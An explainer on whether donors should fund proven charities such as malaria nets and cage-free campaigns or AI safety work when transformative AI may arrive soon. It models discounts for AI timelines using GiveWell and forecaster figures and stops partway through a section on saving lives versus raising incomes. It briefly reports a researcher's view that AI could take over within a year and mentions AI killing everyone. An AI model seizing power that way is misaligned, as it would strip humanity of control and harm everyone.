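# Choosing between proven charity and AI safety work when AI may soon change everything

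## The choice and what it depends on

Some charities do measurable good within a few years, such as by handing out mosquito nets or giving small children medicine to prevent malaria. Researchers have estimated fairly carefully how many deaths these programs prevent per dollar. Near-term concrete charity here means all giving of this kind, which soon brings measurable benefits to identifiable people or animals. AI safety work is research, policy and field-building meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. The two compete for money and staff, particularly within effective altruism, a movement of people trying to find where their money or labour does the most good.

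Proven charities and AI safety work compete more intensely for money now that some forecasters expect transformative AI within a few years, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI might end poverty and disease, in which case a malaria charity may have worked on a problem that would soon have been solved without it, or it might end humanity, including the children the charity saved. Giving the money to AI safety may be right, but these two possibilities alone do not establish that.

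A donor might have $10,000 to give to either a malaria charity or an AI safety organisation, and a worker might face the same choice about a career.

### What each option buys

For malaria charities, donors can consult GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and directs donations to those it finds most cost-effective. It directed $427 million in its 2025 reporting year and estimates that the programmes it supported will save 86,000 lives (GiveWell 2026). Two of its four top charities fight malaria. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets for about $6 each, and Malaria Consortium gives young children preventive medicine during the worst months of the malaria season for about $7 a child. For grants made between 2022 and 2024, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at $5,500 for the nets and $4,000 for the medicine.

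In May 2026, GiveWell approved its largest grant ever. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the $276 million will pay for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death averted, so the donor's $10,000 prevents about 2.4 deaths, compared with 1.8 at the older average cost for nets.

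A net costs $6, but saving a life with nets costs $4,100 because most nets protect someone who would have lived anyway. GiveWell (2024) shows a similar calculation for $3,000 of malaria medicine in Nigeria. The money pays for 2,189 monthly courses, enough to cover 498 children for a season. Without treatment, malaria would kill about 4.1 children a year in that population and among their older neighbours, 2.9 of them during the season that the medicine covers. The medicine cuts those seasonal deaths by 46%, which saves 1.3 lives. GiveWell then lowers the estimate to one life because other funders move some of their money elsewhere when a new donor contributes. The Congo estimate includes a similar correction, as GiveWell thinks 46 million of the 92 million nets would have reached people anyway.

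GiveWell's best guess is that the Congo grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its standard benchmark, but its middle range of estimates runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. The bottom of that range is slightly below GiveWell's funding bar of 6 times the benchmark, which was the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it would still make a grant. GiveWell also checked whether earlier net campaigns in the country had saved children. Its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that, in the rural, high-malaria areas studied, children born in the year after a campaign had 16% lower mortality, though the margin of error for that group just includes no effect. The case for nets rests more on a systematic review of studies across several countries, from which GiveWell derives a 24% to 56% cut in a child's risk of dying from malaria per year of effective protection.

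The next dollar given to a charity tends to do less good than the average dollar (its marginal cost-effectiveness is lower), because charities serve the worst-hit places first. GiveWell (2021) gives a hypothetical example in which the first million dollars of nets saves lives at $5,000 each and the next two million at $8,000. The donor is giving alongside very large funders, including Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has committed $1 billion to GiveWell grants for 2026. GiveWell also expects the cost of saving a life to rise over time. None of this changes the answer by a factor of ten, so "about two deaths prevented" is a reasonable summary of what $10,000 buys.

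Money for AI safety funds more varied work, including measurement, policy and resilience. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimated in 2026 how much AI is speeding up the work of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so that outsiders have some warning if AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published proposals in August 2026 for regulating American AI developers, and in September one of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, testified to a Senate subcommittee. STABL, a research nonprofit launched in November 2026, works on making society better able to withstand harm from AI that is already in wide use.

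At ordinary professional salaries, $10,000 pays for a few weeks of one person's work on AI safety. The donor hopes this work will slightly reduce the probability of a catastrophe, but a household survey can't measure that reduction afterwards.

The same comparison applies to someone choosing a career, but skills take years to acquire and a career is harder to redirect than next year's donation. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, Häberli (2025) argued that every cause should plan for transformative AI, but did not claim that everyone should move into AI safety. Patrick Hoang, a first-year college student, replied that rushing into AI safety would be the right move if transformative AI came within five years, but would leave a person with shallow skills and little experience if it did not. At the time, Hoang gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. On the shortest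 forecasts of late 2026, it arrives before someone who was a first-year student in January 2025 would finish a four-year degree.

### Undercut and outweighed

AI could change the donor's decision in four ways, which call for different evidence. First, it could cut the charity's benefits short, either by solving the problem (if a fully effective malaria vaccine reaches everyone in 2030, nets bought for 2031 will prevent no malaria) or by killing everyone. Second, it could enlarge the benefits, since a child who escapes malaria in 2028 may grow up in a far richer and healthier world than today's. Third, it could leave the charity as good as before but raise the stakes of AI work, because decisions made in the next few years might settle whether humanity survives. Fourth, it could make forecasts of all kinds unreliable. This unreliability counts at least as heavily against an AI safety project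 whose success depends on which companies lead, who governs and how the technology works several years from now as it does against ordinary charity, although it is often used as an argument against the latter.

A charity is *undercut* if AI removes its benefits, and *outweighed* if its benefits remain but AI safety work does more good with the same money. These two cases are the most commonly confused.

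Suppose the donor knows that AI will change nothing in the Congo before 2031, so the nets prevent the 2.4 deaths GiveWell expects. Suppose also that giving $10,000 to an AI safety organisation lowers the probability that AI kills everyone by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, that prevents eight deaths in expectation, more than the nets do. If the reduction is only one in ten billion, the expected number falls to 0.8, and the nets prevent three times as many deaths. Both probabilities are invented, but they show that the choice can depend on how much the donation reduces AI risk, even if AI doesn't affect what the nets achieve.

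Nets can also lose much of their value to AI and still be the better gift. If AI wipes out half of their benefit, they prevent 1.2 deaths instead of 2.4, which is still more than the 0.8 prevented by the AI safety grant. So knowing whether nets will still be useful in 2029 is not enough to make the choice. If they will be, the AI safety grant could still do more good, and if they won't be, the donor still has to find out whether an AI safety organisation can achieve anything with the money.

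### How soon forecasters expect it

A person's AI timelines are that person's probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. In late 2026 informed people hold very different ones.

The AI Futures Project's timelines are near the short end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI progress. This means roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

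Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they infer that AI alone is multiplying the pace by 1.7. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These dates rely heavily on a single estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasts have also moved quickly. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters who revise promptly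 deserve some credit, but a donor should expect further revisions, possibly toward later dates.

Others also think AI could bring major change soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are sceptical.

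Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, the founders of STABL, take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published on the same day as the AI Futures update. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and eventually transform society, but they hold that the pace will depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks, a delay they want to shorten. They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as short-timeline forecasts imply. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

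This is only partly a disagreement about dates. The AI Futures forecasts concern what AI systems will be able to do, while Kapoor and colleagues mostly discuss what happens afterwards in hospitals, companies and government offices. Someone could believe that a superhuman AI researcher will exist in 2027 and still expect most of the world to look familiar in 2030.

### Why a village would still need nets

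For the malaria donor, the second kind of date matters more. Even if an AI outperforms every human scientist, its discovery won't protect a child in Kasaï until people have turned it into a product, tested it, got it approved, manufactured it, funded it, transported it over bad roads and persuaded families to use it.

The Congo grant shows how long the later steps can take, because bed nets need no further discovery. A net costs $6 and works, yet GiveWell estimates that without its money about 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign between 2027 and 2029. According to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, the Global Fund, the world's largest funder of malaria programmes, gives no more than 10% of its malaria money to any one country. Other donors had not filled the gap. Past campaigns ran late because the government could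 not pay for a full round in advance. GiveWell expects about 8% of the nets to be diverted before delivery, and thinks that fighting will probably cancel one or two campaigns. More intelligence might ease some of these difficulties, but a lack of intelligence is not their main cause.

Malaria funders are planning for the disease to persist. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032, and the Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity could use $4 to 5 billion in new money over six years. These plans are not forecasts, and neither organisation specialises in AI.

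The delay between very capable AI and the end of the nets' usefulness could be short in two ways. AI might create so much wealth that nets, or something better, become easy to pay for, and it might run the logistics as well. Or it might kill everyone, which would not have to wait for clinical trials as a new medicine does. A donor who thinks the second outcome is likely should assume a much shorter delay than one who expects things to go well.

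### Three annual chances

A useful quantity for this choice is the *annual chance of obsolescence*, the probability each year that AI changes the world so much, for better or worse, that an intervention's remaining benefits no longer count. Values of 5%, 15% and 40% span most of the disagreement. If the annual chance is a constant *h*, the chance of obsolescence within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

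| Annual chance | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 40% | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |

The first two values roughly match a 25% and a 60% chance within five years. The 5% figure would suit someone who finds Kapoor and colleagues persuasive, or who sees a roughly even chance that AI will remake the world within 10 to 15 years. The 40% figure makes sense only if timelines are very short and the AI affects poor villages with hardly any delay.

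A donor can accept the AI Futures forecast and still belong well below the 40% row. Suppose a donor takes the middle of the forecast's range, a 50% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, and thinks such AI would have an even chance of making nets pointless, through a cure or a catastrophe, before the end of 2028. That is a 25% chance over about two years, or roughly 13% a year. The true figure for this donor is somewhat higher, because the calculation leaves out AI that arrives during 2028 and has that effect within months, but it is still much closer to 15% than to 40%.

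Assuming a constant annual chance of obsolescence is a simplification, and it probably understates the value of nets. If very capable AI arrives in late 2027 and its effects take a couple of years to reach the Congo, the chance of obsolescence is close to zero in 2027 and rises steeply only after a net hung that year has worn out. A donor who fears sudden extinction more than slow progress can count on less of this delay.

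## Counting the good delivered before AI changes the world

The simplest defence of concrete, near-term charity is that later events cannot undo its results. If a net keeps a child in Kasaï from dying of malaria in 2028, nothing that happens with AI in 2031 will change that. The same is true if a hen spends 2027 in an open barn instead of a cage. A cure for malaria or the end of egg farming would make further spending unnecessary, but it would not erase what earlier spending achieved.

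Charity is worthwhile even if AI will soon solve everything, because it can help people before then. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them small children. If AI ended the disease five years from now, about three million people would die of it first, and a donor can prevent some of those deaths.

The argument that this good can't be undone is a poor answer to someone who wants the money for AI safety, because many small benefits, such as a pleasant dinner, can't be undone either. It counters the objection that AI undercuts the value of bed nets, but leaves open whether AI safety work outweighs that value.

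Some of the argument's appeal may come from the fact that a donor who buys nets can be fairly sure of having helped someone. People who care about that have a reason to prefer nets, but it would hold just as well if transformative AI were a century away. One donor also can't be certain of saving a life. If chance alone decides which nets prevent a death, a donation that prevents 2.4 deaths on average prevents none about 9% of the time.

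The argument also covers only benefits that arrive before AI changes the world. A donation made in December 2026 does not save lives immediately, and the Congo campaigns run from 2027 to 2029. So the donor needs to know when each benefit arrives and how likely the world is to change first. A prevented death counts here in the year the child would have died. The value of the rest of that child's life in a world changed by AI is a separate question.

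### The obsolescence discount

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of changing the world each year if it hasn't already, and a net prevents the same number of deaths in each of three years, with each year's benefit arriving at the start of the year. The world has a 40% chance of changing during the first year, in which case only one year's benefit counts. It has a 24% chance (60% of 40%) of changing during the second year, in which case two years count, and there is a 36% chance that all three count. On average, 1.96 of the three years count, or about 65% of the net's benefit.

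The same result comes from multiplying each year's benefit by the chance that the world has not yet changed. If the benefits are *b*₀ now, *b*₁ next year and *b*₂ the year after, and the annual chance is *h*, the expected benefit is

*b*₀ + *b*₁(1 − *h*) + *b*₂(1 − *h*)² + …

The obsolescence discount is the difference between this sum and the plain total. When the benefit is the same every year for *n* years, the share that remains is (1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ) ÷ (*n* × *h*).

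| When the benefit arrives | Kept at 5% a year | Kept at 15% | Kept at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it now | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three equal years from now (a net) | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Three equal years, starting in two years | 86% | 62% | 24% |
| Ten equal years from now | 80% | 54% | 25% |
| Forty equal years from now (an income gain) | 44% | 17% | 6% |
| Forty equal years, starting in eight years | 29% | 5% | 0.1% |

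Counting each benefit at the start of its year overstates the net's share. Counting it in the middle of the year lowers that share from 95% to 93% at the lowest rate and from 65% to 51% at the highest.

The donor's $10,000 would prevent about 2.3, 2.1 or 1.6 deaths at the three discount rates if the nets went up immediately, compared with 2.4 with no discount. If they go up in late 2028, the figures are 2.1, 1.5 and 0.6. Waiting for the nets to go up reduces the discounted benefit more than spreading their protection over three years does. At an average of $4,000 per life saved, the same money spent on seasonal malaria medicine would save 2.5 lives, or about 2.4, 2.1 and 1.5 after the discount if it pays for a season one year away. GiveWell's figures for nets and medicine are almost identical, but a donor with very short timelines should prefer whichever will reach children first, and should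 ask the charity which campaign or season the donation will pay for.

Income gains shrink far more. The forty-year row in the table describes an adult whose earnings rise at once and stay higher for a whole career. A seven-year-old who takes a deworming tablet today won't earn a wage for perhaps another eight years, so the last row fits better, and at 15% a year it leaves only a twentieth of the benefit. Some of the benefit of malaria programmes is also delayed, since children who escape the disease may earn more as adults. GiveWell's overall multiple should therefore shrink faster than the number of deaths averted.

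The discount for AI should depend on how soon a program's benefits arrive. If the annual chance of obsolescence is 15%, a malaria pill keeps nearly all its value, while a school keeps hardly any. Some people ignore this difference and take the same percentage off every cause except AI safety. Donors can instead copy GiveWell's public workbook and enter their own figures in its sheet for moral weights and discount rates. Adding the annual chance of obsolescence to the discount rate is a reasonable approximation.

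Chris Conrad (2026), a grantmaker in alternative proteins, argued in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that funders outside AI mostly haven't adjusted their strategies for AI timelines, even though a 25% to 60% chance of transformative AI within five years is plausible. That is about 6% to 17% a year. For bed nets, this range is an upper limit, because AI's effects would reach a village some time after the technology is developed.

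AI could make some slow projects more useful, so Conrad does not advise simply funding whatever pays off soonest. If AI makes research on cultivated meat (meat grown from animal cells) much faster, for example, regulation could become the main obstacle, and policy work would then be worth more than it is today. A mechanical discount for delay would undervalue such work.

### What survives the change

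The table gives benefits no value after AI has changed the world. That assumption is nearly right for a bed net, since nobody needs one after malaria has gone or everyone has died. Promises and laws are harder to value because they might outlast the change. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) argued in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that donors should also value these at about zero after the change, unless someone has a specific reason to expect them to last.

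Their example is McDonald's promise to use only cage-free eggs. The promise could help a hen after human labour has lost its economic value only if McDonald's, eggs and cages all still exist, and the people or machines running the company honour a pledge made before the economy changed.

Effects that do persist could also turn out badly. West mentioned a declaration that gives every being the right not to have its genes altered in harmful ways. It sounds kind to animals, but West guessed that a permanent version would stop people from engineering farm animals that feel less pain. If good and bad surprises are about equally likely, the expected value is zero even when some effects persist.

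Vaintrob and West, who don't work in animal welfare, spent about three days on the review at the request of the charity Anima International. They expect most things about the world to be different in 2035, but they concluded that the animal welfare field should not change radically yet. They did not compare the field with AI safety.

To show the effect of discounting, Vaintrob and West took researcher Saulius Šimčikas's estimate for Anima International's campaigns in Poland. He had assumed that companies' cage-free commitments would lose their relevance at a rate of 1.5% a year until 2049 and 2.5% a year for the following century, because of catastrophes, cultured meat, animals bred not to suffer and other developments. Under those rates, a commitment has an even chance of still mattering after 37 years. Under the schedule Vaintrob and West preferred, but did not strongly endorse, this falls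 to 9 years. They also mention a simple model of 10% a year, but that would give 6.6 years, so their preferred schedule must use lower rates on average over the first decade. A constant rate of about 7.4% would give 9 years.

The AI discount roughly halves the value of the commitments, a smaller loss than the fall from 37 years to 9 suggests. Šimčikas never credited the campaigns with 37 years of benefit, because the European Union may eventually ban cages anyway. The advocates he consulted typically guessed that a ban would take effect around 2055, so a commitment that a company carries out in 2025 frees hens from cages roughly 30 years sooner. Thirty years of equal benefit are worth about 24 years on his schedule and about 12 at a discount rate of 7.4% a year.

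Šimčikas estimated that future cage-free work in Poland improves about 62 hen-years per dollar, and a discount of half would still leave 31. He stressed that these figures rest heavily on the intuitions of Anima's own staff. That uncertainty is at least as large as the discount. His original schedule also makes little allowance for AI. It draws on forecasts that people will slaughter about as many chickens in 2052 as now and that human extinction before 2100 has a 1% chance, a figure he later said he could have adjusted upward. When a reader asked about short AI timelines, Šimčikas agreed that one could raise the yearly rates.

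Lewis Bollard, a grantmaker in farm animal welfare, objected to treating later effects as almost worthless. In three of the six ways he thought the world might look in 2050, McDonald's promise has become irrelevant because no physical humans remain, people eat completely different food, or they no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, it still matters because the company survives radical change, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or very capable AI never arrives. He saw no obvious reason to think the promise would probably be irrelevant.

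West replied that companies have already used a rise of about 40% in egg prices as an excuse to drop their pledges, and that an upheaval of the global order would give them an even better one. He also thought that in a world where restaurants could run without people, someone would soon find something more profitable than battery cages, possibly something crueller.

Most of this disagreement is about when AI will change the world and how much. Someone who expects AI's impact to be about as large as the internet's, or expects no AI at all, has a reason to choose a low annual chance of obsolescence. Only the argument that McDonald's would survive a radical change bears on what the promise is worth afterwards. The commenters who gave probabilities differed widely on AI's timing and impact. Michael Dickens put 65% on there being no physical humans left, which included a 50% chance that everyone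 dies, while another commenter thought it more likely than not that AI's impact is over ten years away or not so radical.

Even a small chance of surviving the change adds a lot to the expected value of slow work. Let *q* be the probability that a benefit continues in full after the change. A benefit due in year *t* then keeps (1 − *h*)ᵗ + *q* × (1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ) of its value. If the annual chance of the change is 15%, a forty-year benefit keeps 17% of its value when *q* is zero and 33% when *q* is one in five. If the annual chance is 40%, the share rises from 6% to 25%, while the three-year net's share rises only from 65% to 72%. So a donor who thinks a law has even a modest chance of surviving, and of still doing good, shouldn't dismiss legal work, however short the timelines. But the donor needs to explain why the law would survive, and for most corporate pledges West's doubts seem right.

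Future wealth is another reason to discount distant benefits, even if McDonald's carries on as usual. A commenter on *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* pointed out that if the world, or just the donors who care about animals, become far richer, better welfare will cost very little relative to their means. Someone will then probably pay for it, whether or not today's campaigns succeed. The commenter recommended concentrating on large payoffs within about ten years.

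Vaintrob and West suggest a similar, simple rule of ignoring any benefit that arrives more than ten years from now. For a benefit that starts now and would otherwise last forever, this cut-off gives the same total as a flat discount of 10% a year. The totals differ for projects that start late. If the first benefit comes in year eight, the cut-off counts two years of benefit, while the 10% rate counts the equivalent of 4.3. If timelines are short, the cut-off also overvalues benefits that arrive just before it. It counts a benefit nine years away in full, though at 15% a year that benefit keeps only 23% of its value. An annual rate avoids both problems and is barely harder to use.

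A donor can also use the discount to work out how much better a slow project must be to justify the wait. If the chance of AI changing the world is 5% a year, a single benefit ten years away has to be 1.7 times as large as one today. At 15% a year, it has to be five times as large. Good long-term projects might well achieve that. At 40% a year, the benefit has to be 165 times as large, which very few projects could achieve.

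### How a funder might divide its money

Someone giving $10,000 can pick one charity, but a foundation has to decide how much to spend on each kind of work and when. Tristan Cook models this decision in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, dividing interventions into fast and slow. Fast interventions do almost all their good in the year the money is spent. Examples are pain relief medicine and paying people to eat fewer animal products, if they return to their old diets when the payments end. Slow interventions, such as schooling that raises later earnings, keep producing value for many years.

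Cook points out that most of the best-known cost-effective charities work slowly, and that people chose them by adding up benefits over decades. It would be surprising if the same charities also did the most good in their first year, so a donor who expects AI to change the world soon might find better options among faster programmes that evaluators passed over.

In the model, a funder has money *M* that earns real interest at a rate *r*. If it spends *f* a year on fast interventions and *s* on slow ones, its money changes each year by *rM* − *f* − *s*. Fast spending does good only in that year. Slow spending adds to a stock of past achievements that keeps doing good, though a fixed fraction of it wears off each year. Both kinds have diminishing returns, so the funder does not put everything into one. Cook weights the good done at each date by the chance that AI has not yet arrived and by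 a separate discount for other risks, then finds the spending schedule with the highest total. An extra term allows for the funder getting a warning one year before AI arrives and then spending whatever remains on fast interventions.

Cook ran the model with two sets of timelines. The longer set gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and 75% by 2061, and the shorter set gives 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. Both runs otherwise use the same assumptions. Capital grows by 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, the chance of a warning is 50%, and returns diminish equally for both kinds of spending. The best fast intervention does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long run. With the shorter timelines, the funder spends more on fast interventions. Even with the longer timelines, it spends something on fast interventions,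 partly because it has already funded the best slow opportunities.

A donor can use Cook's ratios to work out roughly how high the annual chance of obsolescence must be before a fast intervention becomes a better buy than a slow one. Suppose, to match those ratios, that the slow intervention does one unit of good in its first year and wears off by 5% a year, for 20 units in all, while the fast one does five units at once. If the annual chance of obsolescence is *h*, the slow intervention is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × (1 − *h*)) units. That comes to 10.3 units at 5% a year, 5.2 at 15% and 2.3 at 40%. The fast intervention overtakes it at about 16%, or about 13% with Cook's 3% discount for other risks.

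So the slow intervention's fourfold long-run advantage disappears if AI is as likely to change the world in any given year as some informed people now believe. A donor who sees an even chance of that change by the end of 2030 is assuming a probability of roughly 16% a year. A donor who sees an even chance by 2040 is assuming about 5% a year and should stay with the slow intervention.

Cook offered the model as an illustration and warned that it is sensitive to its inputs and not very robust. It assumes that opportunities to do good stay the same over time, although a good year for malaria funding or a new vaccine would change them. Cook rescaled the AI timelines to keep the calculation within a finite period, and this creates a sudden jump in the probabilities. He also described his treatment of other risks as slapdash. The fivefold first-year advantage is another assumption. Nobody has shown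 that a real programme has it, and a donor would need to find one that does before the break-even rate was useful.

### Sorting real programmes by speed

People call a programme "fast" either because its first benefit comes soon or because its benefits all arrive within a short period. Some programmes are fast in only one of these senses, as this approximate ranking shows.

| Programme | Wait for the first benefit | How long the benefit goes on |
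|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine, vitamin A capsules | Weeks to months | A few months for each round |
| Cash for poor households | Days after payment | Months for food, years for a roof or a cow |
| Childhood vaccines | Weeks after the dose | Mostly the first five years of life |
| Bed nets | None once hung, but campaigns may be years away | About three years |
| Shrimp stunners | About 19 months | Perhaps ten years |
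| Slower-growing chicken breeds | One to two years once buyers commit | As long as buyers keep to the standard |
| Cage-free barns | Months to several years | Decades, if companies keep their promises |
| Deworming, schooling | Some at once, earnings after many years | A working life |
| Law reform | Usually years, plus a phase-in period | Decades |
| Cultivated meat | Probably more than ten years | Indefinitely |

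Life-saving programmes in human health mostly keep their value if timelines are short. A vitamin A capsule, a malaria pill or a measles vaccine protects a child almost immediately, and most of the deaths these prevent would have happened within a few years. Cash helps about as quickly, though the part a family invests pays off more slowly. Deworming and schooling stand to lose the most of any human programmes, because their benefits depend on what children will earn as adults.

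In animal welfare, advocates with short timelines often favour the Shrimp Welfare Project, which gives electrical stunners to shrimp producers so that the animals are unconscious when they die. Vasco Grilo worked through the timing in a reply to Vaintrob and West. After an agreement, the charity needs six to eight months to deliver a stunner and get it running. If another year passes between donation and agreement, the first benefit comes about 1.6 years after the donation. The programme keeps 34% of its estimated value if Grilo ignores benefits beyond five years, and 84% if he ignores those beyond ten. Grilo doesn't accept such early limits himself. He expects full automation of remote work to take about 20 years and considers a discount of 3% a year reasonable.

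A shrimp stunner loses more value under an annual discount than its reputation suggests. Ten years of use starting 1.6 years after the donation keep about 74% of their value at a discount rate of 5% a year, 41% at 15% and 11% at 40%. The stunner is in use soon after the donation, but most of the benefit comes later because the machine stuns new shrimp each year. A malaria pill is a much safer choice if AI timelines are short. Stunning could still be the better choice for someone who thinks it does many times more good per dollar, which depends on how they weigh a shrimp's pain against a child's death.

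Other equipment, like the stunner, starts to help animals as soon as it is running. Slaughterhouses can install machines that stun chickens with gas, and hatcheries can install machines that identify male chicks before they hatch. A few hatcheries and slaughterhouses serve many farms, so campaigners can reach many animals by persuading a few firms. Campaigns aimed at supermarkets or restaurants are slower, because those companies then have to get their suppliers to change.

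Persuading people to eat less meat helps animals only after a delay. American farmers slaughter beef cattle at 18 to 22 months, so the cattle that people will eat over the next year and a half are already alive. When demand drops, prices fall first and farmers raise fewer animals later. Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, live just four to six weeks, but they come from breeding flocks whose birds live to about 16 months. Those birds come from earlier generations of breeding birds. After a sudden fall in demand, farms would keep producing chicks until breeders retired some breeding flocks early. Laying hens live for up to two years, and the delay for eggs is probably between those for chicken and beef.

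Moving hens out of cages takes even longer, because farms must refit a large building or put up a new one, and companies are often slow to start. According to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, companies around the world had made more than 2,750 cage-free commitments by September 2025 and had carried out about 1,400 of them. The deadline for 1,116 commitments was the end of that year. Companies reported fulfilling 175 of those and making progress on another 298, but did not report progress on the remaining 643. Even so, American, European and British farms cage 150 million fewer hens than a decade ago, and Animal Charity Evaluators considers the commitments a major cause. A donor who expects AI to change the world soon should count the hens already out of cages and give much less credit for a new promise with a deadline years away.

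Campaigners think outsiders overstate some of these delays. A farmer who has just filled a barn with young caged hens will wait until they are slaughtered to convert it, but if the flock is near the end of its life, the conversion can be as quick as fitting a gas stunner. Many companies with 2025 deadlines started changing their supply in phases soon after committing. Newer agreements, such as one with the food company Kewpie in Asia, set smaller and earlier milestones.

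The correction on chicken breeds is larger. Fast growth causes broilers a lot of suffering, so campaigners ask companies to buy slower-growing breeds. New demand for these breeds now takes one to two years to meet, because breeders have been building up breeding stock since companies began making commitments. Without that stock, breeders would first have to raise the great-grandparents, grandparents and parents of the farm birds, which could take years. Someone who works on these campaigns supplied both corrections and may be optimistic, but the reasoning about breeding stock is sound. Persuading companies may take longer than breeding the birds. Šimčikas put the chance that slower-growing birds become standard in Poland at only 3%.

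Law reform is usually slow because governments give farms time to adapt, although a court order to stop ongoing cruelty can take effect immediately. Cultivated meat is even slower. In mid-2025, companies sold it only in tiny amounts, and none had an industrial-scale factory.

Campaigns that only postpone harm can do more good than lasting reforms when timelines are short. For example, a campaign that spares five animals a year for ten years spares 50 in total. A lasting reform that spares four a year until farming ends spares 40 if farming ends in ten years and 80 if it ends in twenty. The shorter timeline favors postponement only because it reduces the number of animals the lasting reform spares.

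Anima International's work in Poland is a real example of this. Besides its cage-free campaign, it helps local people oppose new factory farms. Šimčikas guessed that blocking a farm delays production by about a year on average, until another farm, possibly in another country, makes up for it. On that guess, blocking farms gave about 55 animal-years per dollar, slightly less than the 62 for future cage-free work. Discounted at 7.4% a year, the cage-free figure falls to about 31. If the blocked farms would have opened three years from now, the figure for blocking them falls only to about 44, which is higher than the cage-free figure.

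Šimčikas called the length of that delay the weakest part of his estimate and thought it could be anywhere from a week to twenty years, so the reversal is only suggestive. The amount of suffering in an animal-year also varies. Changing a broiler's breed improves its whole life and matters much more to the bird than a better death, so a donor might reasonably wait two years for slower-growing chickens even if a slaughterhouse could install a gas stunner this spring.

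## How AI changes the value of saving a life

The obsolescence discount suits benefits that stop mattering once AI has changed the world, such as a net's protection or a higher wage, but it doesn't suit a saved life. A five-year-old saved from malaria in 2028 will still be a child if AI transforms the world in 2031, so most of the benefit of saving them comes after that. AI might kill the child along with everyone else, change little and leave an ordinary life of about 80 years, or cure disease and ageing so that the child lives very long and very well. The discount makes sense if AI kills everyone, but if AI lengthens lives, saving the child is worth more than it would be without AI.

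The discount removes much of the value of income gains, so AI could affect the choice between saving lives and raising incomes, as well as the choice between either of them and AI safety work.

### Lives and incomes without AI

GiveWell already has to compare saving lives with raising incomes. GiveWell (2025) assigns 1 unit of value to doubling one person's consumption for a year and 134 to saving a five-year-old. Saving a newborn is worth 84 units, saving a forty-year-old 86, and saving someone over 80 only 12. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* very roughly estimates that $10,000 either doubles consumption for about 15 very poor people for one year or prevents two children from dying of malaria. At 127 units for each child between one and four, preventing the two deaths is worth 254 units, while doubling consumption is worth 15. The real gap is smaller, because the figure for cash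 leaves out health benefits and effects on neighbours.

These weights come partly from a survey of 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya, run by the research organisation IDinsight. Its paper *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that respondents valued preventing a death more highly than earlier estimates had assumed. Another IDinsight paper, *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, reports that a substantial share chose to save one more life no matter how many people would have received cash instead. They may have meant it, or they may have chosen differently if the choice had been real. GiveWell calls its own approach unsatisfactory, and the weights don't account for AI lengthening lives.

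Cash can also save lives. In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) report on a randomised trial in 653 Kenyan villages that gave one-time transfers of $1,000 to over 10,500 poor households. Deaths before age one fell by 48% and deaths before age five by 45%. Mothers ate better, worked less around the birth and more often delivered in hospital. The effect faded quickly when the money came more than three months from the birth, so a donor who wants cash to save lives would do better with a programme that pays pregnant women. Deaths fell most in households whose consumption rose little, which suggests that families chose between higher consumption and better child survival.

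### One child against ten incomes

Strawberry Calm, a writer on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI risk, argued that anyone who expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) fairly soon should prefer saving lives to raising incomes. In the example, $5,000 can either save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or give $1,000, about a year's income, to each of five Kenyan families with ten adults in total.

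The model measures how well a life goes by the natural logarithm of the welfare it contains from birth to death. The benefit of a gift is the amount by which it raises this logarithm. Every doubling of welfare counts the same, so going from 5 units to 10 is as good as going from 500,000 to a million.

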